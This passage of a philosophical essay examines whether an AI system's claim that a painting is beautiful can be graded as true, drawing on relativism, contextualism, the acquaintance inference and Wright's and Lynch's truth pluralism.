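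A statement that something is beautiful could be about how people in general respond to it. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) compared beauty ratings from three mid-2025 AI models with those of 511 people, who each rated 18 photographs from a set of 347 on a nine-point scale. The models' average rating was closer to the human average than an individual person's rating typically was. So the models were fairly good at predicting what people on average find beautiful.

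The models also rated photographs too highly. On the line that the researchers fitted to the data, an average human rating of 5 corresponds to a model rating of about 6.2. If we called a photograph beautiful when its average human rating was at least 6, the models would overstate how many photographs were beautiful. The human average also comes from one group, who chose their emotions from a list in Japanese, and another population might have a different average.

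Abe and colleagues also asked about bodily sensations. In people, higher beauty ratings went with stronger sensations in the upper abdomen. In many of the tests on models, there was no such link and higher ratings went with weaker sensations in the hands and feet. People clicked on a map of the body while models gave numbers for seven body parts, which may explain some of the difference. Training may also explain some of it, since one of Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models favours responses that are least likely to imply having a body. The models' reports are therefore poor evidence about whether they feel anything, but they suggest a model can match people's ratings of beauty without matching what people report feeling.

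The sentence may also report the verdict of good critics. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) suggests that developers aggregate the judgements of many "true judges" when they train a model on the preferences of thousands of human raters. This is only partly convincing, because the method does not require raters to have practice, delicacy or the rest of Hume's qualities, and fitting a model to their preferences is not the same as finding a joint verdict.

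*The Algorithmic Eye*, a post on the LessWrong forum, makes a case for treating the models themselves as true critics, since their training data covers many centuries, cultures and genres. They seem well placed for comparison. Delicacy is harder, because the kinsmen tasted the leather in the wine, while a model could only have read descriptions of it. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) gives a small example of the difference. A model rated the word "saline" highly for taste, which fits the word's definition, but people rated it lower, probably because they rarely drink saline.

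*The Algorithmic Gaze* (2025) uses Kant to argue that an AI system can't experience disinterested pleasure. If so, the system doesn't make judgements of taste in Kant's sense. But its statement that something is beautiful could still be true if it describes how people respond, just as a deaf person could truthfully report that an audience loved a concert.

### Praising what one hasn't seen

Saying "It is beautiful" also suggests that the speaker has experienced the thing first-hand, which is called the acquaintance inference. Ninan (2014), in *Taste Predicates and the Acquaintance Inference*, observes that "The lobster rolls are tasty" normally conveys that the speaker has tasted them, and that aesthetic words like "beautiful" and "elegant" also require first-hand knowledge. The lecture slides *Day 4* (Korotkova and Anand, 2021) illustrate the inference with a scene from the film *Stranger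 Than Paradise*, in which a man calls Cleveland a beautiful city with a big, beautiful lake and then admits that he has never been there.

Briesen, in *A linguistic specification of aesthetic judgments*, compares aesthetic statements with statements about colour. If a trustworthy friend tells you that her new bike is yellow, you can tell others that it is yellow. If she tells you that it is elegant, you can say that it is supposed to be elegant, but you can't properly say that it is elegant unless you have seen it. Briesen treats first-hand experience as a condition for asserting the statement appropriately, not for its truth. Seeing a good photograph is often enough, and one can call a mathematical proof elegant without perceiving it.

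The inference survives negation, which is unusual for something merely hinted at. "There is a gas station around the corner" suggests that the gas station is open, but "There is no gas station around the corner" doesn't. By contrast, Ninan notes that "The lobster rolls are not tasty" still suggests that the speaker has tried them. So an AI system can't avoid the suggestion by criticising the painting instead of praising it.

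It matters to a grader whether the suggestion that the speaker is acquainted with the thing is part of what the statement says. On Briesen's account, an AI system that has never seen *The Starry Night* might say something true that it was in no position to say. Kendrick's *The Acquaintance Inference as Scalar Exhaustification* argues instead that the statement *entails* that the speaker is acquainted with the thing. If Kendrick is right and the system isn't acquainted with the painting, its statement isn't true, however beautiful the painting is. Ninan's (2024) account is compatible with contextualism, relativism and expressivism, so the acquaintance inference doesn't seem to show which of these views is correct.

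Ninan discusses exceptions, called "exocentric" uses, in which speakers aren't guided by their own taste. Someone buying cat food might call a brand delicious without having tried it. Perhaps readers should take an AI system's praise this way, as a statement about human taste. But a reader who takes it in the ordinary way will be misled, and the system could easily prevent this by writing "Many people find it beautiful". This wording also makes clear whose responses count, so a grader can check it with a survey.

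Whether a user should believe an AI system that calls a painting beautiful is part of a wider dispute about testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) describes pessimists, who think we can't legitimately form aesthetic judgements on someone else's word, and optimists, who think we sometimes can. Kant was an early pessimist. He wrote that if a man doesn't find a poem beautiful, a hundred voices praising it won't force his innermost agreement. This kind of pessimism isn't a special objection to AI, because it applies equally to the word of a friend or a professional critic.

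Nguyen (2023) gives a less drastic explanation in *Art as a Shelter from Science*. Aesthetic testimony is usable, but we avoid it because we have adopted social norms against using it, much as players accept the rules of a game. On this account, a tourist with one free hour could reasonably let an AI system choose which gallery to visit, but would still have to look at the paintings there to take part in appreciating them.

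## The view that truth is relative to the person judging

John tries a dish of stewed boletus mushrooms in béchamel sauce and says it is delicious. Sara tries it and says it isn't. Each is judging correctly by their own standard. Wright (2021), in *Relativism and the Metaphysics of Value*, uses this case to discuss truth relativism. According to relativists, John asserts and Sara denies the same content, which is true by his standard and false by hers.

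Many people would say that John and Sara disagree and that neither is mistaken. The main argument for relativism is that its rivals can't accept both claims. Realists have to say that one of the two is mistaken, and contextualists have trouble explaining how John and Sara disagree.

### How contextualism loses the disagreement

For a contextualist, John's claim depends on his standard and Sara's on hers, so the two claims are compatible, as Ann's and Ben's were. A contextualist can try to restore the conflict by reading both claims as being about a group. Lasersohn (2005), in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, tests this with an example in which Mary and John are on a roller coaster. Mary says "This is not fun", and John answers "Oh, yes it is!" If "fun" means fun for both of them, John's answer makes no sense, since Mary knows better than he does whether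 she is enjoying herself. If it means fun for most people, John should be able to win the argument by showing her a survey, but he can't.

How people use the word "true" provides similar evidence. MacFarlane, in *Replies to Raffman, Stanley, and Wright* (2016), observes that someone who finds licorice disgusting can say "That's true" in reply to "Licorice is tasty to me", but not in reply to "Licorice is tasty". So the two sentences don't seem to have the same content.

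A contextualist might say that "No, it isn't", said in reply to "It's tasty", means that the other person ought to have different tastes. MacFarlane responds with the example of Sam, a boy who has run away from home and is hiding in the woods. Sam says "It is dark here". Someone who thinks he ought to be in his well-lit living room can't express that by saying "No, it is light here". The contextualist therefore needs to say why the explanation works for "tasty" but fails for "here".

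### A proof that somebody is wrong

Kölbel (2004), in *Faultless Disagreement*, defines a faultless disagreement as a case in which one person believes something, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. He then gives a short proof that there are no such cases. Applied to the mushrooms, it goes:

1. John believes that the dish is delicious, and Sara believes that it isn't.
2. If it is delicious, what Sara believes is not true.
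3. If it isn't delicious, what John believes is not true.
4. It is a mistake to believe something that is not true.
5. So John or Sara has made a mistake.

Realists accept the conclusion, and contextualists deny the first step. An expressivist might object that "delicious" isn't the kind of word that makes a sentence true or false. But Kölbel points out that the proof also works without the word "true", if we replace the fourth step with "If something is not so, it is a mistake to judge that it is". Expressivists who want evaluative judgements to have a logic will probably accept this replacement.

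Kölbel instead changes the fourth step to say that it is a mistake to believe something that is not true *in one's own perspective*, where a perspective assigns a truth value to every proposition. John's belief is true in his perspective and Sara's is true in hers, so the proof fails. A person can't simply choose a perspective. If anchovies disgust you, you can't have one in which they are tasty. Everyone's perspective assigns the same truth values to propositions about how many chairs are in the room, so if two people disagree about the number, at least one of them is still wrong.

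Kölbel discusses a drawback of this view, using an argument by Huw Price. People who disagree usually exchange reasons because they assume that at least one of them is mistaken. Without this assumption, they would have much less reason to talk and would lose a good way of finding errors. Kölbel replies that we can keep the assumption in disagreements about chairs and drop it in disagreements about sardines. This seems right about sardines, but people argue about paintings at length and often learn from it, so it is less obvious that we should drop the assumption there.

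### The rule and its verdicts

Semanticists often treat the content of a sentence as a set of pairs, each made up of a time and a possible world (a complete way things could be). "The chili contains pork" is true at some of these pairs and false at others. Lasersohn's version adds a third item, an individual called the judge. "The dish is delicious" is then true at the actual world, now, with John as judge, and false at the same world and time with Sara as judge. Two contents contradict each other if no combination of judge, time and world makes both true. "The dish is delicious" and "The dish is not delicious" meet that test, so John and Sara contradict each other.

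MacFarlane (2011), in *Relativism*, makes explicit whose standard counts. His rule, leaving out time, is:

A statement made in context c and assessed from context a is true if and only if its content is true in the world of c by the standard of a.

The facts about the dish come from the situation in which the speaker made the statement, and the standard comes from whoever is assessing it. Suppose that Priya, at the next table, also dislikes the dish, and that a year later John has gone off cream sauces. The rule gives these verdicts:

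| Assessor | John's "It is delicious" | Sara's "It is not delicious" |
|---|---|---|
| John, at dinner | True | False |
| Sara | False | True |
| Priya | False | True |
| John, a year later | False | True |

Each row contains only one "true", so no assessor can accept both statements, and the view thus preserves the disagreement between John and Sara. The view also explains why neither speaker is at fault. MacFarlane suggests that we should assert only what is true as assessed from our own current context, and both speakers did so.

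A view can make truth depend on a standard without making it relative to the person judging. MacFarlane, in *Précis of Assessment Sensitivity* (2016), describes a view on which John and Sara dispute a single content whose truth varies with tastes, but the speaker's taste always determines whether a statement was correct. Every entry in both columns of the table would then be "true". MacFarlane counts this view as a form of contextualism because there is still an absolute answer to whether John spoke truly.

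Contextualists and relativists differ about when people must retract a statement. MacFarlane's example is a ten-year-old who says that fish sticks are tasty and grows up to find them disgusting. A contextualist can let the old statement stand, while a relativist thinks the adult must retract it, even though the child did nothing wrong. MacFarlane admits that it is hard to find out whether people do this. Asking "Were you wrong to say that?" is a poor test, for example, because a retraction needn't be an admission of fault.

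Retraction can't distinguish relativism from realism either, since a realist who changed her mind about fish sticks would also take back the claim. MacFarlane argues against realism about taste that if we thought tastiness was objective, we would be much slower to call food tasty when we knew that our peers disagreed. This argument is reasonable for food, but it is less clear that it extends to beauty, and Lasersohn deliberately leaves the words "good" and "beautiful" out of his theory.

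### The missing fact

A correspondence theorist will ask which fact makes John's statement true. *Relativism and the Metaphysics of Value*, Evers's reply to Wright's paper of the same title, raises this question about the sentence "Damien Hirst is a great artist". Evers suggests that a relativist might describe truth as a relation between a proposition, a perspective and the world. The correspondence theory, as usually defined, does not include a perspective, but one might still hope to treat the relativist's account as the same theory with a perspective added.

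Evers argues that the hope fails. On paper, we can relativise the truth of any sentence to anything. We could relativise the truth of "Smoking causes cancer" to the state of someone's hair, but this would be nonsense because hair has no bearing on what the sentence is about. So a relativist has to explain how standards bear on whether Hirst is great. The easy explanation is that the sentence is about a standard, but that is the contextualist's view, and it would mean that people with different standards aren't disagreeing about Hirst. The relativist must therefore say that the sentence ascribes greatness to Hirst without mentioning anyone's standard, much as a non-naturalist realist would. But relativists also think that the world, apart from the people who judge it, contains no greatness, so the sentence has nothing to represent.

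Relativists could reply that people's standards create facts about greatness. Evers finds this mysterious, because the existence of such facts would depend on the judge, yet they wouldn't be facts about the judge. They also wouldn't explain anything. People respond to Hirst's work and form opinions of it, and we don't need to add that they perceive a fact their standards have created. Wright thinks the position is even worse than Evers suggests, because John and Sara can assess the dish at the same moment, and a single world would then have to make it both delicious and not delicious.

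Evers concludes that relativism turns into error theory. If evaluative statements describe facts that don't exist, they can't be true by anyone's standard. This would be a bad result for relativists, who wanted to show that many of these statements are true.

One possible solution is to identify deliciousness with a function that takes a world and a standard and returns the set of things that are delicious in that world by that standard. This is close to the two-place version of beauty, which takes an admirer and an object. Few people doubt that functions exist, so the property would no longer be mysterious. Evers replies that this confuses a property with a way of modelling it, as if a graph of an object's temperature were the temperature. A person with no sense of taste could know exactly which things the function picks out without knowing what deliciousness is. This is a good reason to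 think that deliciousness isn't a function, but it needn't matter much to a grader, who mainly wants to know which things the function picks out.

### Wright's dilemma

Evers assumes that evaluative statements represent facts. Wright thinks a relativist like MacFarlane has to give up this assumption, and argues for this conclusion by asking which fact John's statement could represent.

The fact that makes John's statement "The dish is delicious" true might be one that doesn't depend on anyone's standard, such as how much cream is in the sauce. But if that fact were enough to make the statement true, the statement would be true for Sara too, and standards would make no difference to its truth. Alternatively, it might be the fact that the dish is delicious *by John's standard*. But Sara can accept that fact and still deny that the dish is delicious, so it isn't what she and John disagree about.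 As there seems to be no other candidate, Wright concludes that the statement doesn't represent a fact at all.

Wright considers a possible counterexample, a simple outline drawing of a hand with the thumb on the right. It depicts a left hand if it shows the back of the hand, and a right hand if it shows the palm. Suppose Sara says it correctly depicts a left hand and John says it doesn't. Both can be right if they have different viewpoints in mind, and the drawing certainly represents something. So perhaps a statement can also represent the world correctly from one perspective and incorrectly from another.

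Wright replies that the viewpoint changes what the hand must be like for the drawing to be accurate. If someone tells you that it is an accurate picture of a particular glove, you don't know whether the glove is for the left hand or the right until they add which side the picture shows. So the viewpoint helps determine the drawing's content, and we can ask whether the drawing is accurate only after that content is settled. In MacFarlane's theory, by contrast, the content is complete before anyone applies a standard to it, and the truth value still varies with the standard.

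This reply seems correct, and the drawing is a better model for contextualism. A relativist might answer Wright's dilemma by saying that the dish's flavour and John's palate together make the statement true for John. That explains when John should call it true. But Sara accepts the same facts about the flavour and his palate, so the statement doesn't correspond to them the way "It contains cream" corresponds to the fact that the dish contains cream.

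Relativism can thus avoid Evers's objections, but only by giving up correspondence for evaluative statements. Wright then asks why anyone would still need relative truth. If statements about value don't represent facts, realism about value is already false, and we can use a deflationary notion of truth for those statements.

We would still need to explain why people say "This is fun" as well as "I'm enjoying this". Wright imagines John on a roller coaster, saying that the ride is terrific fun. John then notices his companions' grey faces and retreats to "Well, I am enjoying it, anyway". People can also withdraw such claims for moral reasons. When the comedian Tommy Cooper slid down the stage curtain during a trick, most of the audience laughed until they realised he was having a heart attack, which proved fatal. Although they had found his fall funny, it wasn't. Wright suggests that we use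 the impersonal form to present a response as one others might share, and that we withdraw the claim when the response turns out to be unusual, unreliable or cruel.

MacFarlane had already replied to an earlier version of this proposal in 2016. The word "tasty" occurs in countless complex sentences, such as "If it's tasty, I'll finish it", and a theory has to specify when it is right to assert or retract each of them. Truth at a world and a standard gives a systematic way to do this, and Wright hadn't supplied another. The Frege–Geach problem poses much the same challenge for expressivists, and the challenge is a strong reason for linguists to use MacFarlane's framework. But the framework doesn't bring back correspondence, because MacFarlane treats "true as assessed from a" as a technical term and explains it by the rules for making and retracting assertions, without saying that anything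 matches a fact.

### A world for every standard

Wright also describes a form of relativism that keeps the correspondence theory. It starts from a view associated with Aristotle, that the future doesn't exist yet. Suppose someone predicts a sea battle for tomorrow. Today no fact makes the prediction true, but if the ships are fighting tomorrow, it will be true then. The prediction's content and the definition of truth stay the same, but the facts change. We can think of each moment as having its own world, containing only the facts that exist by then.

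We could also say that each standard has its own world. John's and Sara's worlds contain the same mushrooms, sauce and restaurant, but only John's contains the fact that the dish is delicious. Each statement then corresponds to the facts, or fails to, in the ordinary way. Carol Rovane calls this view multimundialism. On this view, no single world has to make the dish both delicious and not delicious, and the content of a statement doesn't have to include a standard.

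Another problem is that, on this view, John and Sara don't disagree. They are describing different worlds, much as two people might describe different cities when one says that it is raining in Edinburgh and the other says that it isn't raining in Timbuktu. According to Wright, Rovane openly accepts this. *Interworld Disagreement* discusses the idea that people in different possible worlds can disagree, which some arguments for relativism assume. This idea might help the multimundialist, but it isn't obvious what the two people would disagree about if each is right about their own world and neither is talking about the other's.

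Wright admits that multimundialism may also look like an exotic way of assuming that relative facts exist. A multimundialist also has to say, oddly, that John and Sara are in different worlds of taste while they talk over dinner. Kölbel, by contrast, says that two people talking to each other are always in the same possible world, and uses this to distinguish worlds from perspectives.

Relativists therefore have to give up correspondence for evaluative statements if they want a shared content for John and Sara to dispute. Otherwise they lose their main advantage over contextualists, which was explaining how the two disagree.

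### Is either side as good as the other?

Since 2021, relativists' replies have concentrated on a different objection, from Maria Baghramian and Annalisa Coliva. They argue that relativists can't say both that two people genuinely disagree and that their views are equally valid. In Sara's row of the table above, John's statement is false, so it is hard to see how she could regard it as being as correct as her own view. MacFarlane (2021), in *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism*, agrees that this is the central problem for relativists, but argues that his view can keep both the disagreement and something worth calling equal validity.

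Pérez-Navarro (2022), in *Equal Validity or Nonneutrality*, recommends that relativists give up equal validity and say only that no point of view is privileged. Pérez-Navarro thinks this is enough to make sense of faultless disagreement. The proposal is attractive because "Both views are equally valid" sounds like a judgment made from no point of view, which relativists shouldn't expect to be able to make. Sara can say that John is wrong and add that her standard has no special authority. But these replies defend faultless disagreement without supplying the fact that Evers asked for.

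Wright once proposed handling faultless disagreement by weakening classical logic, so that we could deny that both parties are free of mistakes without concluding that one of them is mistaken. Kölbel objected that this doesn't let us say that the parties are blameless in any sense. In *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement* (2021), Wright rejects both his earlier proposal and the relativist's account, and turns to alethic pluralism, the view that truth is a different property in different subject matters.

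### Recording the standard

A relativist grader who marks "*The Starry Night* is beautiful" as true has to say by what standard. Hautamäki (2022) puts relativist verdicts in the form "p is true in relation to r", where r might be a taste, an aesthetic standard or a culture. The grader would therefore record "true by Ann's standard" and "false by Ben's". A model trained to predict individual raters' verdicts could produce entries of this form. "He painted it on wood" would be false by every standard, so the grader could leave the standard out.

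Even if everyone who considered the sentence "It is better than a beginner's copy" agreed that it was true, it wouldn't be true absolutely, because some possible standard ranks the copy higher. Lasersohn makes a similar point about chili, which isn't objectively tasty just because the few people who have thought about it happen to agree. On his account, a grader who adopts no one's standard can still understand the sentence but can't call it true or false.

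The entry "true by Ann's standard" is an ordinary factual claim, and the grader can get it wrong, for instance by misjudging Ann's taste. So a relativist can grade such entries against facts, even though no fact settles whether the painting is beautiful.

The grader also has to decide whose standard to use. People usually judge by their own, but Lasersohn describes exceptions. A father who says the merry-go-round was fun may mean that it was fun for his two-year-old. Someone who says "Come on! It'll be fun!" is talking about what the listener will enjoy. Likewise, when an AI system recommends an exhibition to a user, the user's standard seems the right one.

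MacFarlane's rule for truth has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on the speaker's standard. If a system with no tastes writes "It is beautiful", the statement is true as Ann assesses it and false as Ben does. It is harder to say whether the system was entitled to make the statement, because MacFarlane's condition for assertion depends on the speaker's standard, which the system may not have.

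Relativism also affects what graders should do when they disagree. *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* argues that a faultless disagreement never gives either side a reason to revise its belief. If that is right, graders have no reason to reconsider their verdicts on the painting's beauty just because they disagree. They should check that neither has overlooked something, such as a bad reproduction, and then record both verdicts.

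## The view that truth differs from subject to subject

Alethic pluralists think that what makes a statement true depends on its subject matter. On their view, "Van Gogh painted *The Starry Night* in June 1889" may be true because it corresponds to a fact, while "*The Starry Night* is beautiful" may be true because the statement has some other property. A relativist grader, by contrast, records whose standard a verdict relies on.

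The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* (2012) calls the scope problem the main motivation for pluralism, the view that truth differs from subject to subject. Correspondence seems a good account of truths about ladders and ladles but a poor one of truths about comedy or fashion, and coherence seems to suit law better than the physical world. Crispin Wright, whose *Truth and Objectivity* (1992) is the best-known statement of pluralism, suspects that each traditional theory is right about some subjects but wrong when generalised to all of them. In *A Plurality of Pluralisms* (2013), he wants to be able to call it true that a joke is funny without having to believe in comic facts "out there".

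### One role, several properties

Pluralists have to explain why all these properties count as *truth*. Wright's answer is that truth has a role, which we can describe with a list of platitudes that hold whatever the subject. *Truth: A Traditional Debate Reviewed* (1998) lists seven:

- To assert something is to present it as true.
- Some truths may be out of a particular thinker's reach, and perhaps out of everyone's.
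- If a statement can be true or false, so can its negation and the compounds that contain it.
- A true statement corresponds to reality, or "tells it like it is".
- A statement can be true without being justified, and justified without being true.
- What is true at one time is true at all times, once we adjust the tense.
- Truth doesn't come in degrees.

Wright intends the fourth platitude, which seems to support the correspondence theory, only as a paraphrase that anyone can accept, including people who don't believe in facts as a kind of thing.

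Wright derives the fifth from the schema that deflationists start with, "It is true that p if and only if p":

1. It is not true that p if and only if not-p. (Negate both sides of the schema.)
2. It is true that not-p if and only if not-p. (Put "not-p" into the schema.)
3. So p fails to be true exactly when not-p is true.

If we replace "true" with "justified", the third line fails. Nobody is justified in saying that van Gogh sneezed on the day he finished the painting, but that doesn't justify anyone in saying that he didn't. So truth can't be the same as justification.

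Any property that satisfies all the platitudes within a subject can count as truth there. Wright (1998), in *Comrades against Quietism*, compares this with identity. For material objects, being the same thing is a matter of continuity through space and time, while for the directions of two lines it is a matter of the lines being parallel. The word "same" isn't ambiguous despite this difference, and Wright thinks "true" isn't either.

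In *Truth as One and Many* (2009), Michael Lynch also starts from platitudes, but he holds that truth is a single property, which correspondence and other properties "manifest" in different subjects. This difference matters when an argument combines subjects.

Wright's conditions for a statement to be truth-apt are easy to meet. The sentence must combine in the usual ways with "not", "if" and "believes that", and there must be recognised grounds for asserting it. "It is beautiful" meets both conditions. Its use after "if" causes the Frege–Geach problem for expressivists, but for Wright that use is part of what makes the sentence truth-apt.

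### Warranted, and staying warranted

Wright proposes superassertibility as the truth property for some evaluative subjects. A statement is superassertible if someone could, in the world as it is, get enough information to justify accepting it, and that justification would survive however much more they learned. Misak (2026), in *Reclaiming Pluralism from the Truth Pluralist*, summarises the usual division as correspondence in science, coherence with axioms in mathematics, and superassertibility in ethics and comedy.

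Suppose a critic has studied *The Starry Night* and has good grounds for calling it beautiful. The statement is superassertible if those grounds would survive more visits, better light, wider knowledge of painting and the best arguments of people who dislike it. A majority vote wouldn't be enough, since a majority can be badly informed, but Hume's test of time looks like fairly good evidence of superassertibility.

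"Van Gogh painted it in June 1889" is probably superassertible as well, but that can't be what its truth consists in, because a historical statement can be true when all the evidence has gone. Wright accordingly limits superassertibility to subjects that meet three conditions:

- We can know in advance that every truth in the subject is knowable.
- The relevant evidence never goes permanently out of reach.
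- Nobody knows a thing if they would have to ignore the balance of the evidence to go on claiming it.

Wright suggests that questions of moral and aesthetic *principle* arguably meet these conditions. The second condition is harder to meet for a verdict on one object, such as "It is beautiful" said of a painting, because the main evidence comes from looking at the painting, which can fade or burn.

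The definition also doesn't specify what counts as good grounds for calling something beautiful. A realist and a follower of Hume could both accept the definition but still disagree about which critics to listen to, so a grader who adopts superassertibility still needs a theory of aesthetic evidence.

Suppose good critics disagree about whether a painting is beautiful, and nobody can tell whether further study would settle the matter. A grader can't mark both "It is beautiful" and "It is not beautiful" as untrue, because the derivation above shows that if the first isn't true, the second is. *Realism, Pure and Simple?* (Wright 1994) proposes giving up classical logic for subjects where truth can't outrun the evidence but some questions may never be settled. We then have no guarantee that one of the two statements is true. The grader should leave both ungraded, which is different from marking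 them "neither true nor false".

### Correct and incorrect

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on aesthetic judgement, Nick Zangwill makes the more modest proposal that calling a judgement of beauty true may mean only that it is correct and the opposite judgement is incorrect. This needs to hold only for a significant proportion of judgements of beauty, and it doesn't commit anyone to an aesthetic reality that the correct judgements match.

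Zangwill contrasts this with the deflationist's thin notion of truth, which applies even to "Canary wine is nice". There is no right answer about whether the wine really is nice, so on Zangwill's account the truth of that judgement wouldn't make its opposite false.

The contrast is hard to keep in this form. The thin schema already prevents "The wine is nice" and "The wine is not nice" from both being true, since the wine would then be both nice and not nice. Zangwill presumably needs the idea that someone who prefers Budd's random notes to Bach has gone wrong, while someone who dislikes the wine hasn't. The entry also admits that it is hard to understand why people *ought* to judge one way if beauty isn't a real property of things. So normative truth, as we might call it, describes how people treat judgements of beauty, but a grader would still need to know what makes such a judgement correct.

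### Must somebody be at fault?

Wright's notion of Cognitive Command makes the idea of going wrong more precise. A subject has Cognitive Command if we can know in advance that any disagreement in it, unless due to vagueness or the like, involves a cognitive failing by someone. History seems to meet this condition. If Ann dates the painting to June 1889 and Ben dates it to May, at least one of them has misread a document, trusted a bad source or otherwise formed a false belief.

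Wright treats this as a test of whether statements represent facts in more than the platitudinous sense. If two cameras photograph the same scene from the same place and the pictures don't match, at least one camera is faulty. If judgements of beauty represent a feature of a painting in a similar way, then when two people study the same painting and reach opposite verdicts, something must have gone wrong in how at least one of them judged it.

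A realist might say that beauty passes the test easily, because whoever has the false belief has failed simply by having it. Wright accepts this for subjects where the truth could be impossible for anyone to detect. But if we don't think that beauty could stay hidden from everyone for ever, there should be a flaw in how the mistaken person reached their verdict, and we should in principle be able to recognise it without first deciding whether the painting is beautiful. It is far from obvious that there is any such flaw in how Ann or Ben judged the yellow of the stars.

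The test applies to a whole subject, so one dispute of this kind would be enough to show that beauty lacks Cognitive Command. That wouldn't make all judgements of beauty equally good, since someone who ranks a beginner's copy above the original may still have missed a great deal.

Timothy Williamson objected that every subject passes the test trivially, even taste in rhubarb. Wright restates the objection as an argument about two people, one of whom says that rhubarb is disgusting while the other denies it:

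1. Suppose that neither of them has a failing.
2. If rhubarb is disgusting, the person who denies it has a failing. That contradicts the supposition, so rhubarb isn't disgusting.
3. But then the person who says that it is disgusting has a failing, which contradicts the supposition again.
4. So it is not the case that neither has a failing.

Wright accepts all this but denies that one of them must therefore *have* a failing, because that step relies on the classical rule that two negations cancel out. A parallel argument would show that if two people disagree about whether a patch of colour on the border between red and purple is purple, one of them must be in error, and that seems wrong.

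This reply still doesn't let us call the dispute about rhubarb faultless. Price reports that by 2013 Wright had amended the view to allow faultless disagreement about claims such as "Sushi is delicious".

Superassertibility may also bring Cognitive Command with it, but only where a question has a stable verdict, because anyone who denies a superassertible statement there has either missed some evidence or misjudged it. We can't know in advance that every question about beauty has such a verdict.

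### Two concepts of truth, or several kinds of correspondence

In *"True" as Ambiguous*, Kölbel (2007) argues that the word "true" expresses two concepts. The deflationary concept applies to anything a person can think or say, including that porridge tastes great. The substantial concept is the one philosophers have traditionally argued about. Kölbel proposes that substantial truths are deflationary truths of an objective kind.

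On this proposal, the statement about June 1889 is true in both senses. Someone who admires the painting can call "It is beautiful" true in the deflationary sense, while leaving open whether beauty is objective enough for the statement to be a candidate for substantial truth. This is simpler than Wright's view because we don't have to find a special property for each subject. Cognitive Command could still serve as a test of objectivity.

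Correspondence theorists can also allow for variety within their own theory. "The cat is on the mat" corresponds directly to a cat, a mat and a relation between them. "Sherlock Holmes lives on Baker Street" can't correspond in this way, because Holmes doesn't exist. Terence Horgan and colleagues therefore hold that correspondence is often indirect, and that the semantic standards of a conversation help determine what the world must be like for a statement to be true. Ulatowski, in *Is Correspondence Truth One or Many?*, quotes Lynch's description of the result as a spectrum, with statements about works of art between the two ends. Horgan and colleagues regard direct and indirect correspondence as forms of a single relation. Ulatowski argues that if there are several correspondence relations, the correspondence theory is itself a weak form of pluralism.

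Gila Sher openly accepts pluralism about truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that truth is always correspondence but takes different forms, and that moral statements arguably correspond to the psychological or sociological structure of the world.

These proposals would let "It is beautiful" correspond to something even if there is no mind-independent property of beauty. But near the far end of Horgan's spectrum, semantic standards determine what is true almost by themselves, so it is hard to see what "correspondence" adds. Going that far may also be unnecessary, because if beauty consists in how certain people respond, ordinary correspondence to facts about those people is enough.

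### An argument that crosses subjects

The best-known objection to pluralism, which Christine Tappolet raised in 1997, concerns arguments like this one:

1. Every painting by van Gogh is beautiful.
2. *The Starry Night* is by van Gogh.
3. So *The Starry Night* is beautiful.

The argument is valid, so true premises should guarantee a true conclusion. But suppose the second premise is true by correspondence and the conclusion by superassertibility. Then the argument doesn't preserve correspondence, because the conclusion lacks it. Superassertibility can't generally be the property preserved either, since a painting could be by van Gogh even if nobody could ever find evidence of it.

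JC Beall answered with an idea from logics with more than two truth values, which mark some of those values as "designated" and count an argument as valid if designated premises guarantee a designated conclusion. Correspondence and superassertibility could both be designated. Tappolet replied that being designated then looks like a single, universal way of being true. Wright accepts something similar. He holds that if the premises of a valid argument fall under the concept of truth, so does the conclusion, and he sees no good reason to insist that one substantial property must lie behind the concept. This seems an adequate answer, since valid arguments on Wright's account don't lead from truths to falsehoods, which is what people want from them.

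Lynch holds that truth is one property and can therefore give the textbook answer that validity preserves truth. The difficulty is explaining how having another property, such as superassertibility, makes a statement true. Lynch originally proposed that a property manifests truth if it has every feature that we can know by reflection to be essential to truth.

Wright argues that Lynch's view comes close to refuting itself. If Lynch is right, one of truth's essential features is that both correspondence and superassertibility can manifest it. But correspondence doesn't manifest superassertibility, so superassertibility lacks one of truth's essential features and can't manifest truth. Lynch responded by counting only the features that belong to our ordinary concept of truth. Wright answers that careful reflection on that concept would still lead us to the same feature. Lynch could exclude whatever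 takes too much reflection to notice, but how clever people are shouldn't determine how two properties are related.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Lynch's theory seems to be a kind of monism, the view that there is only one way of being true. That would be a problem for a committed pluralist, but it need not be one for someone who only wants to grade statements as true.

A single sentence can also cross subjects. "Van Gogh painted it in June 1889 and it is beautiful" joins a historical claim to an aesthetic one, which raises the question of which kind of truth the whole sentence has. Wright replies that the sentence is true because each part is true. Monists have to say much the same, unless they believe in a conjunctive fact in addition to the two separate ones. Graders who split answers into single claims avoid the question.

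A more damaging objection comes from W. V. Quine and Mark Sainsbury. Sainsbury grants that it is one thing for "This tree is an oak" to be true and another for "Buster Keaton is funnier than Charlie Chaplin" to be true. But the difference between trees and humour is enough to explain this contrast, so we don't need two kinds of truth as well. Similarly, a footballer can score from a corner or off a teammate's head, but there is only one property of scoring a goal.

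According to the encyclopedia, pluralists have yet to answer this properly. If the objection is right, the argument about van Gogh's paintings causes no difficulty, because truth is the same in every subject and only beauty needs a special account. Cognitive Command would remain useful, since someone who believes in a single kind of truth can still ask whether every dispute about beauty involves a failing.

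### Adding the marks together

Pluralism makes it less clear what a single accuracy score measures. With "The painting is anguished" again left out, there are four factual statements and three evaluative ones. A system that gets all four factual statements and one evaluative statement right scores 5 out of 7, or 71%, and so does a system that gets two factual statements and all three evaluative ones right.

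Lynch holds that the five statements share the property of truth, while Wright holds that they all fall under the concept of truth, but in different ways. Wright, following Douglas Edwards and others, compares truth with winning, which requires checkmate in chess and pegging out in croquet. We can count a club's wins across both games, but we can't use the total to decide whether to hire its members for a croquet match.

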